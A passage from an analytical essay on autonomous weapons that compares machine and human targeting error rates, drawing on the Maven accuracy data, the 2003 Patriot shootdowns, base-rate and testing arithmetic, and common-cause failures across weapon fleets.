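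When the Pentagon released the results in 2007, an official stressed that the troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 10% who admitted mistreatment. But the distinction between thoughts and actions is fair for the attitude questions, because a soldier who tells a researcher that civilians deserve no respect may still treat them properly.

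The survey is good evidence that some soldiers behave badly under stress. It is much weaker evidence of how many civilians they kill, because the acts it counted were mostly hitting people and damaging property. It also can't show that a robot would do better. Arkin acknowledged that it was too early to know, and he listed distinguishing fighters from civilians among the unsolved problems.

Removing anger would also have done little to protect the people in the Uruzgan convoy, who died because a warning did not reach the right person. Arkin's argument is most convincing when applied to a frightened soldier at a roadblock. According to CNA, incidents at checkpoints and around convoys became the main way US forces killed civilians in Iraq as the insurgency grew.

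### Compared with whom?

A robot that can wait before firing might well improve on that frightened soldier, but so might a robot with a human operator in another building. The legal scholar Michael Dorf made this point in Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance*. Remotely piloted drones already keep soldiers out of danger, a benefit people credit to autonomous weapons. The advantages of an autonomous weapon over a remotely piloted drone are that it reacts faster and keeps working when the enemy jams the radio link.

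Drone strikes don't necessarily set a high standard for comparison, though. Lewis reported that in Afghanistan the rate of civilian casualty incidents for drones was ten times that for manned aircraft, despite the drones' good cameras and small warheads. The causes were a complicated chain of command, poor information sharing, and commanders who trusted the technology so much that they adopted inadequate targeting procedures. Lewis cautioned that the result was specific to that period and setting, but it shows that keeping operators safe isn't enough to protect civilians.

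An army could also keep its human crews and use AI to check them. If software is good enough to detect children in a video, it can warn the crew about them without being authorized to fire. Lewis recommended using machine learning to study patterns of civilian life and to predict the wider effects of an attack. One coalition strike on a bridge in Raqqa, for example, reportedly killed no civilians but cut the city's main water pipe, leaving an estimated 200,000 people without safe water.

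Soldiers can also reduce their error rates without new technology. After an incident at Bala Balouk in May 2009 killed at least 26 Afghan civilians, General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of international forces in Afghanistan, made protecting civilians a priority. Planners began studying an area's normal activity before an operation and placing snipers in advance so that troops would have less need to call for artillery or bombs. Civilian casualties from these forces fell over time, with no apparent harm to the mission or the troops' safety. Other things in the war were also changing, so the reforms may not explain the whole decline.

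To see how much the choice matters, suppose an army plans 1,000 attacks and can carry them out in five ways. As before, a wrongful attack kills four civilians on average and a correct one kills 0.5.

| Who carries out the attacks | Wrongful attacks | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ground troops under fire | 200 | 1,200 |
| Drone crews | 100 | 850 |
| Autonomous weapons | 80 | 780 |
| Drone crews with a software check | 40 | 610 |
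| Drone crews following best practice | 50 | 485 |

In the fourth row, the software flags 60 of the crews' 100 wrongful attacks and the crews call those 60 off, so they carry out 940 attacks. In the last row, better planning halves the crews' errors and cuts collateral damage to 0.3 deaths per correct attack.

The autonomous weapon kills 420 fewer civilians than the ground troops, and it may also save many soldiers. It kills 70 fewer civilians than ordinary drone crews, but 170 more than crews with a software check. Even with the same planning as crews following best practice, at 0.3 deaths per correct attack, it would kill 596 civilians, which is more than those crews kill.

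Dorf set a suitably high standard by imagining weapons less likely to harm civilians than humans acting alone, remote pilots, or humans who use AI but make the final decision. Even then, Dorf had no strong view on whether using them would be acceptable. Defenders of autonomous weapons often use a much lower standard, comparing a machine that engineers hope to build with soldiers who behaved badly.

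### Cutting the people who protect civilians

Human targeting, the baseline for judging autonomous weapons, has been changing quickly in the United States. The Pentagon created the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme in 2022, after the Kabul strike and press investigations into other attacks. According to ProPublica's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026), about 200 people worked on it. Their job was to map where civilians were before an attack and, when something went wrong, to find out why.

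Former staff told ProPublica that about 90% of that effort was gone by March 2026. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, cut its team from ten people to one, then refilled a few posts for the war with Iran. Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. The center also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments.

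Senior officers had wanted to keep more of the civilian-protection programme. According to The Advocate, Hegseth polled them on three options: cut 65% of the staff but keep the programme running, leave only a small office in Washington, or close it. Nine commanders chose the first option and two rejected all three. Hegseth still gutted the programme (Rose and Allam, 2026, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*). By the end of August the Pentagon was considering partially restoring it (WNMU-FM, 2026, *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*). In September the United States did not attend a multinational meeting on protecting civilians, part of an effort it had co-founded (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

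It is hard to say how many deaths the staff cuts caused, because the administration also broadened the categories of permitted targets and ordered many more strikes. The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, a figure that excludes the strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett argue in *From Promise to Peril* (2026) that the retreat from this work contributed to more casualties. Several former officials agree, and they are probably right. Critics of the programme had argued that the law of war and existing procedures already protected civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate.

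Cuts like these can make an autonomous weapon look better without any change to the weapon. Suppose the army in the example dismisses its planners, and its drone crews slip from best practice back to ordinary performance, so civilian deaths rise from 485 to 850. An autonomous weapon that kills 780 civilians would have added 295 deaths before the cuts, but now it appears to save 70 lives. Losing the records makes this harder to notice. Lewis wanted states to compare the rates at which autonomous and ordinary weapons hit the wrong people, which is impossible if nobody records the human mistakes.

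### What a bad baseline can justify

A baseline is for measuring added harm. If the army would otherwise have sent the ordinary crews, the autonomous weapon prevents 70 deaths, even if a better-run army could have saved more people. Someone who can't restore the planners and must choose between the crews and the weapon has a good reason to choose the weapon.

But the government that dismissed the planners could bring them back, so it can't justify 780 deaths by pointing to the 850 that its own cuts made likely. The duty of precaution, which Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) applied to the Minab strike, also doesn't depend on past performance, so an army that can feasibly do better doesn't meet it just by matching its old error rate.

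This standard could also favour autonomous weapons. Lewis suggested that if they proved less dangerous to civilians than human-operated weapons, the duty to take feasible precautions might require states to use them. But the same duty would apply to software checks on human crews or well-staffed planning offices where these would save more lives.

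## How often machines pick the wrong target, and how that can be shown

Comparing machines with soldiers also requires the machines' error rate. Public figures are scarce, and most of them measure something else.

### Three kinds of mistake

A weapon may select the right tank but miss its aim point and hit the house next to it, in which case the remedy is better guidance. Or it may accurately hit a tractor because its software classified the tractor as a tank. That error requires better sensors or training data.

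The hardest mistakes involve a person the camera shows clearly. The software correctly identifies a man with a rifle, but he may be a farmer guarding his animals, a soldier trying to surrender, or one too badly wounded to fight. The law of war protects all three. He differs from a lawful target in what he is doing, who he is with and what happened a minute ago, and a single image may show none of that. A weapon that aimed and recognized objects perfectly would still kill the surrendering soldier if its instructions were to attack armed men.

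A 2019 American strike in Syria shows how such a mistake can go unmeasured. During the raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, computer vision from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that produced the Maven Smart System, detected a vehicle carrying a farm labourer and two friends. A ground commander called in an attack in which the friends were killed and the labourer lost his right arm, according to Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, a summary of an investigation by The Intercept and Airwars. The US military rejected the labourer's claim. A test of object recognition would count the detection as a success, because the object was a vehicle.

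Even the way software marks a person on a screen can affect whether a viewer judges that person to be a target. When Maven's developers first tried the software in Somalia, they had to decide whether to mark people with a box or a blob. A blob could hide a weapon on a person's shoulder, as the journalist Katrina Manson explained in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026).

### What Maven's 60% measures

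The best-known accuracy figures for military AI are Pentagon data on Maven that Bloomberg published in 2024. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

Maven only proposes targets, and people check them, so these figures don't mean that 40% of the resulting attacks hit the wrong target. A single accuracy figure also may not show what kind of mistake the software makes. On a battlefield with 100 tanks, one program might find 60, miss 40 and flag nothing else, while another might find all 100 but also flag 67 tractors. Someone could describe either program as 60% accurate, but only the second would lead a weapon to destroy tractors.

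Accounts of Maven's performance also vary greatly by place and source. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week into its first combat trials, the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) recounts from Manson's history of the project that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, though more than half of its detections were wrong. The algorithm assessed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off. But during one live raid, it detected someone hiding in the bushes whom all the human analysts had missed.

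The models' success rates fell most when they were moved to new terrain. Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle instead of yellow dust, according to The Economist's review of the book, *Point, click, destroy*. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. Manson told The Wire China that the algorithms could not recognise objects in snow or distinguish working tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off. Scores recovered after the Americans collected new satellite images and had the companies retrain the algorithms, but this took time.

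The 2024 figures are old by the standards of AI, and current algorithms are probably better, though it is hard to tell from outside by how much. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that a Maven algorithm could recognise a Chinese destroyer, but that accuracy at sea was still lower than anyone would want. On a boat with one camera, a drop of spray could interrupt the tracking. Manson also said that efforts to put automatic target recognition on American drones had not succeeded, partly because algorithms arrived late and were hard to fit onto many kinds of drone.

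Officials have published figures for speed more readily than for accuracy. The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in no fail mission for U.S. intelligence* reports that the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's image recognition, said the best way to judge a year was by how quickly the models ran, and that delays had fallen by 80% in one year. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in Iraq, but it gives no accuracy figure.

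The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has at least begun to check the reliability of computer vision models formally, through a pilot programme launched in 2024 (DefenseScoop, *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*, 2024). By 2025 it had accredited two models, one of them in Maven (MeriTalk, *NGA expands Maven AI system in year of AI, Whitworth says*). The Maven Smart System now has more than 100,000 users (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that introducing Maven had made targeting more accurate. Strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia rose after Maven arrived, but American policy on strikes was also changing, so the rise does not prove that the software made targeting worse.

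Targeting software can also overestimate its accuracy. Livingstone reports that an experimental Air Force targeting program in 2021 was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but rated its confidence at 90%. The general who disclosed this blamed the training data. A rule allowing such a weapon to fire only at 90% confidence would seem strict to the army that set it, but three out of four of the weapon's targets could be wrong.

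### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air defence system is closer to an autonomous weapon than Maven, which leaves the attack to people. In automatic mode, Patriot fires at incoming threats unless an operator stops it. American and allied forces took about 60 Patriot units to the invasion of Iraq in 2003, mainly to shoot down ballistic missiles.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. Commanders then ordered Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check each target again before firing.

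That safeguard failed within weeks. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how radar interference created the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready allowed them to fire. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the interceptor shot down the jet, killing the pilot. According to Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, a military investigation concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile.

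The machine and the officer both contributed to the error. The software produced a false track, and the officer either did not know or had forgotten what the system would do with the order. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the Patriot, also blamed the Army for teaching crews to trust the system without question. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that the radio equipment meant to identify friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises.

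The Patriot's error rate depends heavily on what one counts. It engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them did any damage. It also shot down two friendly aircraft, so two of its 11 engagements were mistakes, an error rate of 18%. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the Patriot shot down only one aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. Both figures are correct, but a comparison with soldiers requires the rate per engagement.

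People made similar mistakes in the same war. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy missile site. More recently, New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* reports that in December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American jet over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jet for a Houthi missile. Both pilots survived.

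### Ukrainian drones and the meaning of a hit

Camouflage causes a different problem for Ukrainian drones. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captured "less than half" of targets because they were camouflaged. It worked better in large offensives, when vehicles were in the open. Matviyuk's company wants more autonomy in its drones, but for now it leaves the final decision to an operator to protect civilians. Every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Livingstone also left the final decision to an operator.

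Matviyuk's figure covers real targets that the software failed to capture, which is mostly a problem for the army. It does not measure how often the software captured something that was not a target, an error that may kill civilians.

Hit rates for drones that guide themselves over the last kilometre also need care, because a hit usually means that the drone reached whatever it had locked onto, whether or not that was the right target. Suppose 100 drones choose their own targets, 20 of them lock onto the wrong thing, and 80% of each group reach what they chose. There will be 80 hits, 16 of them on the wrong target. If better guidance raises the hit rate to 95%, there will be 95 hits, 19 of them on the wrong target. The error rate is still 20%, but three more drones have hit the wrong target.

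A high hit rate is much more reassuring if a pilot chose the target before jamming cut the link, because the drone is less likely to crash into something else. But it is weak evidence that software could choose the target, since a human did.

### When most of the people in view are civilians

Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, asked in 2003 why Patriot missile batteries were shooting at aircraft at all. He told the Los Angeles Times (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*) that the coalition controlled the skies over Iraq, so almost any plane there had to be American or British. This is an argument about the base rate, or how common real targets are among everything a weapon might attack.

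Base rates matter at least as much when the targets are people. If one in 20 people in a town of 2,000 is a fighter, the town has 100 fighters and 1,900 civilians. A classifier that is right 95% of the time about each group would flag 95 of the fighters and 5% of the civilians, which is another 95 people. Half of the people it flags would therefore be civilians, even though it classifies 95% of the town correctly.

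In general, if b is the share of fighters, s the chance of flagging a fighter and f the chance of flagging a civilian, the share of flagged people who are civilians is

(1−b)·f / [b·s + (1−b)·f]

The same classifier gives very different results in different places:

| Fighters among the people in view | Civilians among those flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5% |
| 1 in 5 | 17% |
| 1 in 20 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 84% |
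| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |

If the weapon attacks everyone it flags, the right-hand column is its error rate. A manufacturer therefore cannot give a weapon's error rate without saying where the army will use it. Software that scores a whole population for likely fighters, as Israel's Lavender reportedly did in Gaza, operates towards the bottom of the table. The Patriot was further down still, with more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile, so its error rate was 18% even though it attacked only one friendly sortie in 20,500.

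Long searches make a wrong attack more likely. Horowitz described to Schneider a munition that checks one image after another until it finds a Russian tank. If it flew over an area with no tanks and 200 civilian vehicles, and had a 1% chance of mistaking each vehicle for a tank, the chance that it would attack one of them would be 87%. Every attack in an area without real targets is an error, however accurate the classifier is.

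A human analyst who is right 95% of the time would also flag 95 civilians in the town. But analysts usually have a reason to suspect someone, such as an intercepted call, before they look at the picture, and this raises the base rate.

An army could give a machine the same advantage by adding a second check. If that check also catches 95% of fighters and clears 95% of civilians, and its mistakes are independent of the classifier's, about 90 of the 95 flagged fighters will still be flagged, along with about five of the flagged civilians, and the error rate will fall from 50% to 5%. But two programs that examine the same blurred image will often make the same mistake, as will an officer who has already seen the machine's answer. The second check needs different information to help much.

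Choosing the right place can help even more. According to Manson, American planners argue that if the military warned civilian ships to leave an area during a war at sea, almost every ship left there would be hostile. If 99 ships in 100 were enemy ships, a classifier that was right only 70% of the time would still pick an enemy in 99.6% of its attacks. This is a good argument for using autonomous weapons at sea before using them in cities, but it depends on the warning having worked, and a fishing crew without a radio may not have heard it.

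### Three thousand attacks without a mistake

Suppose an army wants to show that a weapon's error rate is below one in 1,000. It runs realistic trials in which the weapon chooses and attacks targets, and the weapon makes no mistakes. How many trials are enough?

If the true error rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without an error is (1−p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 0.001, the army needs enough trials that a weapon with an error rate of exactly 0.001 would have had no more than a 5% chance of such a clean record:

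0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The army therefore needs about 3,000 trials. As a rule of thumb, n trials without an error show that the error rate is below about 3/n. One error raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials, so running just a few more trials after an error is not enough.

It can be practical to show that a weapon is better than poor human targeting, even though it is very difficult to show that it hardly ever errs. If human crews make mistakes in 10% of attacks, 29 trials without an error are enough to show that the machine does better. A machine with a true error rate of 5% will probably make some mistakes in testing, but about 200 trials would give it roughly an 80% chance of showing that it beats the crews.

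The trials also have to be independent. Testing the software on 3,000 video frames of the same tank is closer to one trial than to 3,000, because whatever causes an error in one frame will probably cause one in the next.

An average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose one trial in 500 includes a person trying to surrender, and the weapon attacks a third of these people. It will make this mistake about once in 1,500 attacks, so if it makes no other mistakes, it meets the standard of one in 1,000. To find the weakness reliably, the army would have to test surrenders separately, with people raising their hands, dropping their rifles, waving shirts, or lying wounded beside a weapon they can no longer lift. Every situation that matters needs its own trials, and someone has to think of each situation beforehand.

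### Why a test range is not a war

These calculations hold only if the trials resemble the war. Maven's failure in the Philippines shows what can happen when they don't. Thousands of error-free trials in the Afghan desert would have been strong evidence of a low error rate there, but not in jungle or snow. An army often does not know where its next war will be, and may have to fight the opening days with algorithms that have not been trained or tested for that place.

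The enemy will also try to fool the weapon. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall 2017), an article by an analyst on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, warns that deception can fool machines in ways that would not fool people, because machines lack the common sense to check faulty data. A test that samples situations at random may include a confusing one only once in 1,000 trials, but an enemy who discovers that situation can create it every day.

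Deception can endanger civilians even when its only purpose is to protect fighters. If fighters switch from military trucks to ordinary pickups, the weapon will stop finding them. The attacking army can accept that or retrain the software to attack pickups, which farmers also drive.

Retraining creates a further problem, because the army has not tested the new version of the software. In Ukraine, the Americans asked companies to improve Maven's algorithms overnight. That was probably the right decision for a system whose detections people would check. For an autonomous weapon, it would be unclear after each overnight update whether the earlier 3,000 trials still counted. Engineers can run recorded scenes through the new version within hours, which should reveal whether old mistakes have returned. It is less likely to reveal new ones, because the recordings contain only situations somebody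 has already met.

Hall describes safety reviews that begin early in a weapon's development and says safety work should continue throughout the weapon's life. That is sensible, but a review designed for a missile that changes every few years will be hard to apply to software that changes every week.

### Are people tested any better?

Soldiers don't have to carry out 3,000 attacks without a mistake before going to war. Armies test human judgement far less than that, and a country that required such proof from everyone would have to disarm its infantry. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's team had trouble saying whether its algorithms were better than people, partly because it had no measurements of the people. Measurements of human performance, such as the 84% figure for analysts, are rare.

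The Patriot shootdowns and the Air Force program that was right a quarter of the time show that a machine can be worse than a human. One member of the team told Manson the opposite, that "the machine can't be worse than a human", and said an algorithm would never have taken the shot in a friendly-fire incident from 2011. That incident is still a fair reminder that when a machine is unproven, the person who would otherwise decide is often unproven too.

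People's lack of testing is less alarming than a machine's would be, because we have long experience of how people fail and they usually cope with an unfamiliar background. *Point, click, destroy* reports that a new algorithm may need 10,000 labelled images to learn its task. A soldier trained in a desert doesn't need that many pictures to recognise people surrendering in snow. We can therefore learn more from a few tests of a soldier than from a few tests of a classifier.

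Machines have a different advantage in that they can keep exact records. A weapon can store the image it used, the label it assigned and its confidence in that label. Engineers can then show the same image to a corrected version and see whether it makes the same mistake. Nobody can retest a frightened soldier's memory this way. Once engineers have found a correction, they can install it in every weapon of that type, whereas an army has to train each new soldier separately.

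But the log records the software's output, which may not match what happened. If a drone mistakes a tractor for a tank and destroys it, the log will show a destroyed tank unless someone inspects the wreck and corrects the record. A one-way attack drone destroys its log when it explodes, unless it has already transmitted the data. In Ukraine, the jamming that makes autonomy necessary may also block that transmission.

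An army must also be willing to act on what it learns. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of automating air defence, and a senior member of the team that investigated the 2003 shootdowns later said Hawley had predicted everything that happened. The Army then changed the Patriot's procedures and taught crews to question the system. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events didn't follow the script.

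## When one fault affects many weapons at once

Engineers who fix a mistake in one weapon can install the fix in every weapon of that type, but this copying also spreads any mistake they missed. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight American F-22 fighters crossed the international date line and all their onboard computer systems shut down. The Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Each jet had a different pilot, but they all failed because they ran the same code. Paul Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, points out that everyone knew the date line existed, yet testing had not revealed what the software would do there.

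This was a common-cause failure, which premise 4 of the bounded-harm argument leaves out. Even if each weapon can do only limited damage, many could still fail on the same day.

Driverless taxis, which Schneider used as a hopeful comparison for autonomous weapons, have also failed in this way. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis froze at once in Wuhan, trapping some passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). There were some collisions but no reported injuries, and this was the second mass robotaxi failure in under four months, according to Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026).

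US Navy drone boats running Lattice, autonomy software from the defence company Anduril, had a similar failure in May 2025. More than a dozen boats went idle during a test, and sailors spent the night towing them to shore, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. The taxis and the boats stopped when they failed, but a weapon with a targeting fault may keep attacking.

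### Ten errors or a thousand

Suppose an army makes 1,000 attacks in a campaign, with an error rate of 1%. If the errors are independent, about 10 attacks will go wrong, and the chance of more than 30 is below one in ten million. If one shared fault causes all the errors, the average is still 10 per campaign, but one campaign in 100 produces 1,000 errors and the other 99 produce none. At four deaths per error, that one campaign results in 4,000 deaths.

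Most real fleets would fall somewhere between these extremes. Let N be the number of attacks, p the error rate, and ρ the correlation between the errors in any two attacks, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always happen together. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number of errors typically strays from the average, is

σ = √(N·p·(1−p)·[1 + (N−1)·ρ])

For 1,000 attacks with a 1% error rate, the standard deviation of the number of errors is about 3 if errors are independent and about 100 if they are perfectly correlated. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises it from 3 to 10. A larger fleet doesn't average this variation out. Across 100,000 attacks, the expected number of errors is 1,000, and the standard deviation is about 3% of that if errors are independent but about 100% if their correlation is 0.01.

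The two campaigns in the example have the same average number of deaths, so they are equally bad if the 1% figure is correct and every death counts the same. But 4,000 deaths in one night could widen a war in a way that ten scattered errors would not, and the army is unlikely to know that the figure is 1%. If a fault depends on conditions that all the weapons share, a thousand attacks in one campaign may count as only one test of it. By the 3/n rule of thumb, the army would need about 300 campaigns without a shared fault, each in new conditions, to show that the chance is below 1% per campaign.

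Shared faults are at least easier to notice. A commander may put ten scattered errors down to bad luck, but should be alarmed to hear of 20 identical ones in an hour. The number of deaths then depends on how quickly someone can stop the weapons.

### How much damage before someone steps in

Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, based his account of risk on that delay. He assumed that the weapon works lawfully under most conditions, and asked what happens when it stops doing what its operator intended. Its "damage potential" is the harm it could do before a person corrects it or it stops by itself. This depends on the munitions it carries, how fast it attacks, how far it can travel and how long people take to intervene. Nobody can correct a distant weapon without a communications link to it.

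Scharre compared four weapons that hunt radars, two real and two hypothetical, and supposed that all four had the same faulty targeting software:

- The HARM is a missile that a pilot fires at a known or likely radar. It flies for about four and a half minutes and sees little on the way, so it has few chances to find a wrong target. If it does hit one, the pilot can decline to fire another.
- The Harpy is a loitering munition that can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. It can still hit only one target, but it is more likely to come across a wrong one, and the operator may be unable to recall others already in the air.
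- A reusable drone could carry several missiles and radio a person for approval before each attack. After one wrong strike, that person could refuse the rest.
- The same drone without the approval step could go on attacking until it ran out of missiles. It might stay up for 8 to 24 hours and roam for thousands of miles.

The explosives on each missile could be identical in all four cases. What changes is how many wrong attacks can happen before someone intervenes.

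The last step in Scharre's account is replication. Identical weapons usually have identical flaws, so an army has to add up the damage potential of every weapon of that type in operation at once. A simple formula captures most of this:

D = n × min(m, r·t, k) × h

Here n is the number of weapons in operation and m is the number of munitions each carries. Each weapon makes r attacks an hour for t hours before someone stops it, and has k wrong targets within reach. As before, h is the number of civilians an average wrongful attack kills. The smallest of the three quantities in the brackets limits how many wrongful attacks each weapon can make.

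Suppose 50 drones share a fault that makes them attack the wrong targets, and plenty of those targets are in reach. Each drone carries eight missiles and fires one every 15 minutes, killing four people each time. If operators stop the drones after 15 minutes, the drones will have killed 200 people in 50 wrongful attacks. If nobody can stop them, they will run out of missiles after two hours, having killed 1,600 people. A single drone could have killed at most 32.

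The delay, t, includes the time people need to understand what is happening. During a Pentagon test off California in June 2025, an autonomous boat lurched forward while another vessel was towing it. Its autonomy mode had come on, and the towboat's captain had no way to take control. Within three minutes, the towboat capsized, the autonomous boat turned back towards the captain in the water, and another crew pulled him out. According to an excerpt from Manson's book in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the safety lock.

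A shared fault can also overwhelm the people who are supposed to intervene. In December 2025 a power cut left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company's taxis treat dead traffic signals as four-way stops but occasionally request confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, but so many requests arrived together that the replies were late, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The same could happen to the supervisors of a drone swarm. If 100 drones request help at once and five people each need 30 seconds per drone, the last replies arrive after ten minutes.

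### Accidents with no single cause

A shared software error is a fairly simple kind of fault. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied accidents in which several small faults combine. He argued that such accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex, so that parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next before anyone can react. He called them normal accidents because they result from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

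The standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and more than two hours to find the open one. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost $1 billion.

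Scharre applied the theory to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, in which machine faults combined with operator mistakes. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, argues that autonomous weapons are likely to be both complex and tightly coupled. It adds that machine learning makes hidden interactions harder to find, because even the people who run a trained network do not fully understand what it has learned.

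Backups, the usual remedy, can also share a fault. In 2011, a tsunami knocked out 12 of the 13 backup generators at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. If each had had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of losing at least 12 would have been about one in 85 billion. But most stood on low ground behind the same flood walls, which the wave went over. UNIDIR warns that backups can also cause accidents by making a system harder to understand and by encouraging people to take more risks.

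A rival theory, high reliability theory, holds that a well-run organisation can operate dangerous technology very safely, and American submarines are good evidence for it. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, then introduced a strict safety programme, SUBSAFE. By the time Scharre wrote, the Navy had lost only one more, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Scharre doubted that every military unit with autonomous weapons could match this record, since even other countries' submarine fleets had not.

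Anything with a fixed chance of failure will fail eventually, so calling accidents inevitable doesn't show that they are frequent. A chance of one in 10,000 per year comes to only about 1% in a century. The theory is more useful as a warning that nobody can calculate the rate in advance. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100, while its managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. The second loss, Columbia, came fewer than 100 missions later, so the engineers were probably closer. An army's managers may be just as optimistic about a new weapon.

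### When the enemy picks the moment

In war, the enemy looks for ways to make weapons fail, whereas nobody wanted the reactors at Three Mile Island or Fukushima to fail. Scharre lists three ways to attack an autonomous weapon. Attackers can break into its software (hacking), feed it false signals (spoofing), or learn its habits and exploit them, which he calls behavioural hacking. An attack that works against one weapon will probably work against the others of the same type.

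An enemy can also make a shared fault more harmful by choosing when to exploit it. A random fault might appear when only five drones are flying, but an enemy who finds a flaw can wait until 500 are, which makes n in the formula as large as possible. A clean record then proves little, because the enemy may still be waiting. An enemy could also use the flaw to switch the weapons off just before an offensive, which might get far more of the army's own soldiers killed than a few wrong attacks would.

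Some of the defences conflict with one another. An army could cut its weapons' radio links so that nobody can break in through them, but then its own operators could not stop the weapons. Scharre thought this would be a "strange choice", since malicious code can also arrive during maintenance. UNIDIR notes that a commander will not want weapons to be too predictable, because an enemy could counter them more easily. But less predictable weapons may also fail in ways that operators can't foresee and so can hardly avoid.

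Jamming is a cruder way to affect many weapons at once. If a fleet's drones attack on their own whenever they lose contact, as some Ukrainian drones do in the last kilometre of flight, a powerful jammer could turn all the drones in an area into autonomous weapons in the same minute. Any flaw in how they choose targets would then affect all of them while nobody could correct it.

### People share faults too

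Scharre argued that human variety protects an army from mass failures. One person's mistake can kill many people, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake. This argument is convincing for errors of perception, but less so for errors caused by bad orders and wrong maps, which mislead everyone who relies on them. In the war against Islamic State, many different crews made the same mistake for years because they relied on overhead video that could not show people inside buildings.

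But each person who receives a bad order or a wrong map has a chance to notice the mistake. On 17 April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E was steering a weapon towards coordinates that headquarters had supplied for a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture from the weapon's camera sharpened to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The crew's recording later showed the outline of a church and nothing that was clearly a radar.

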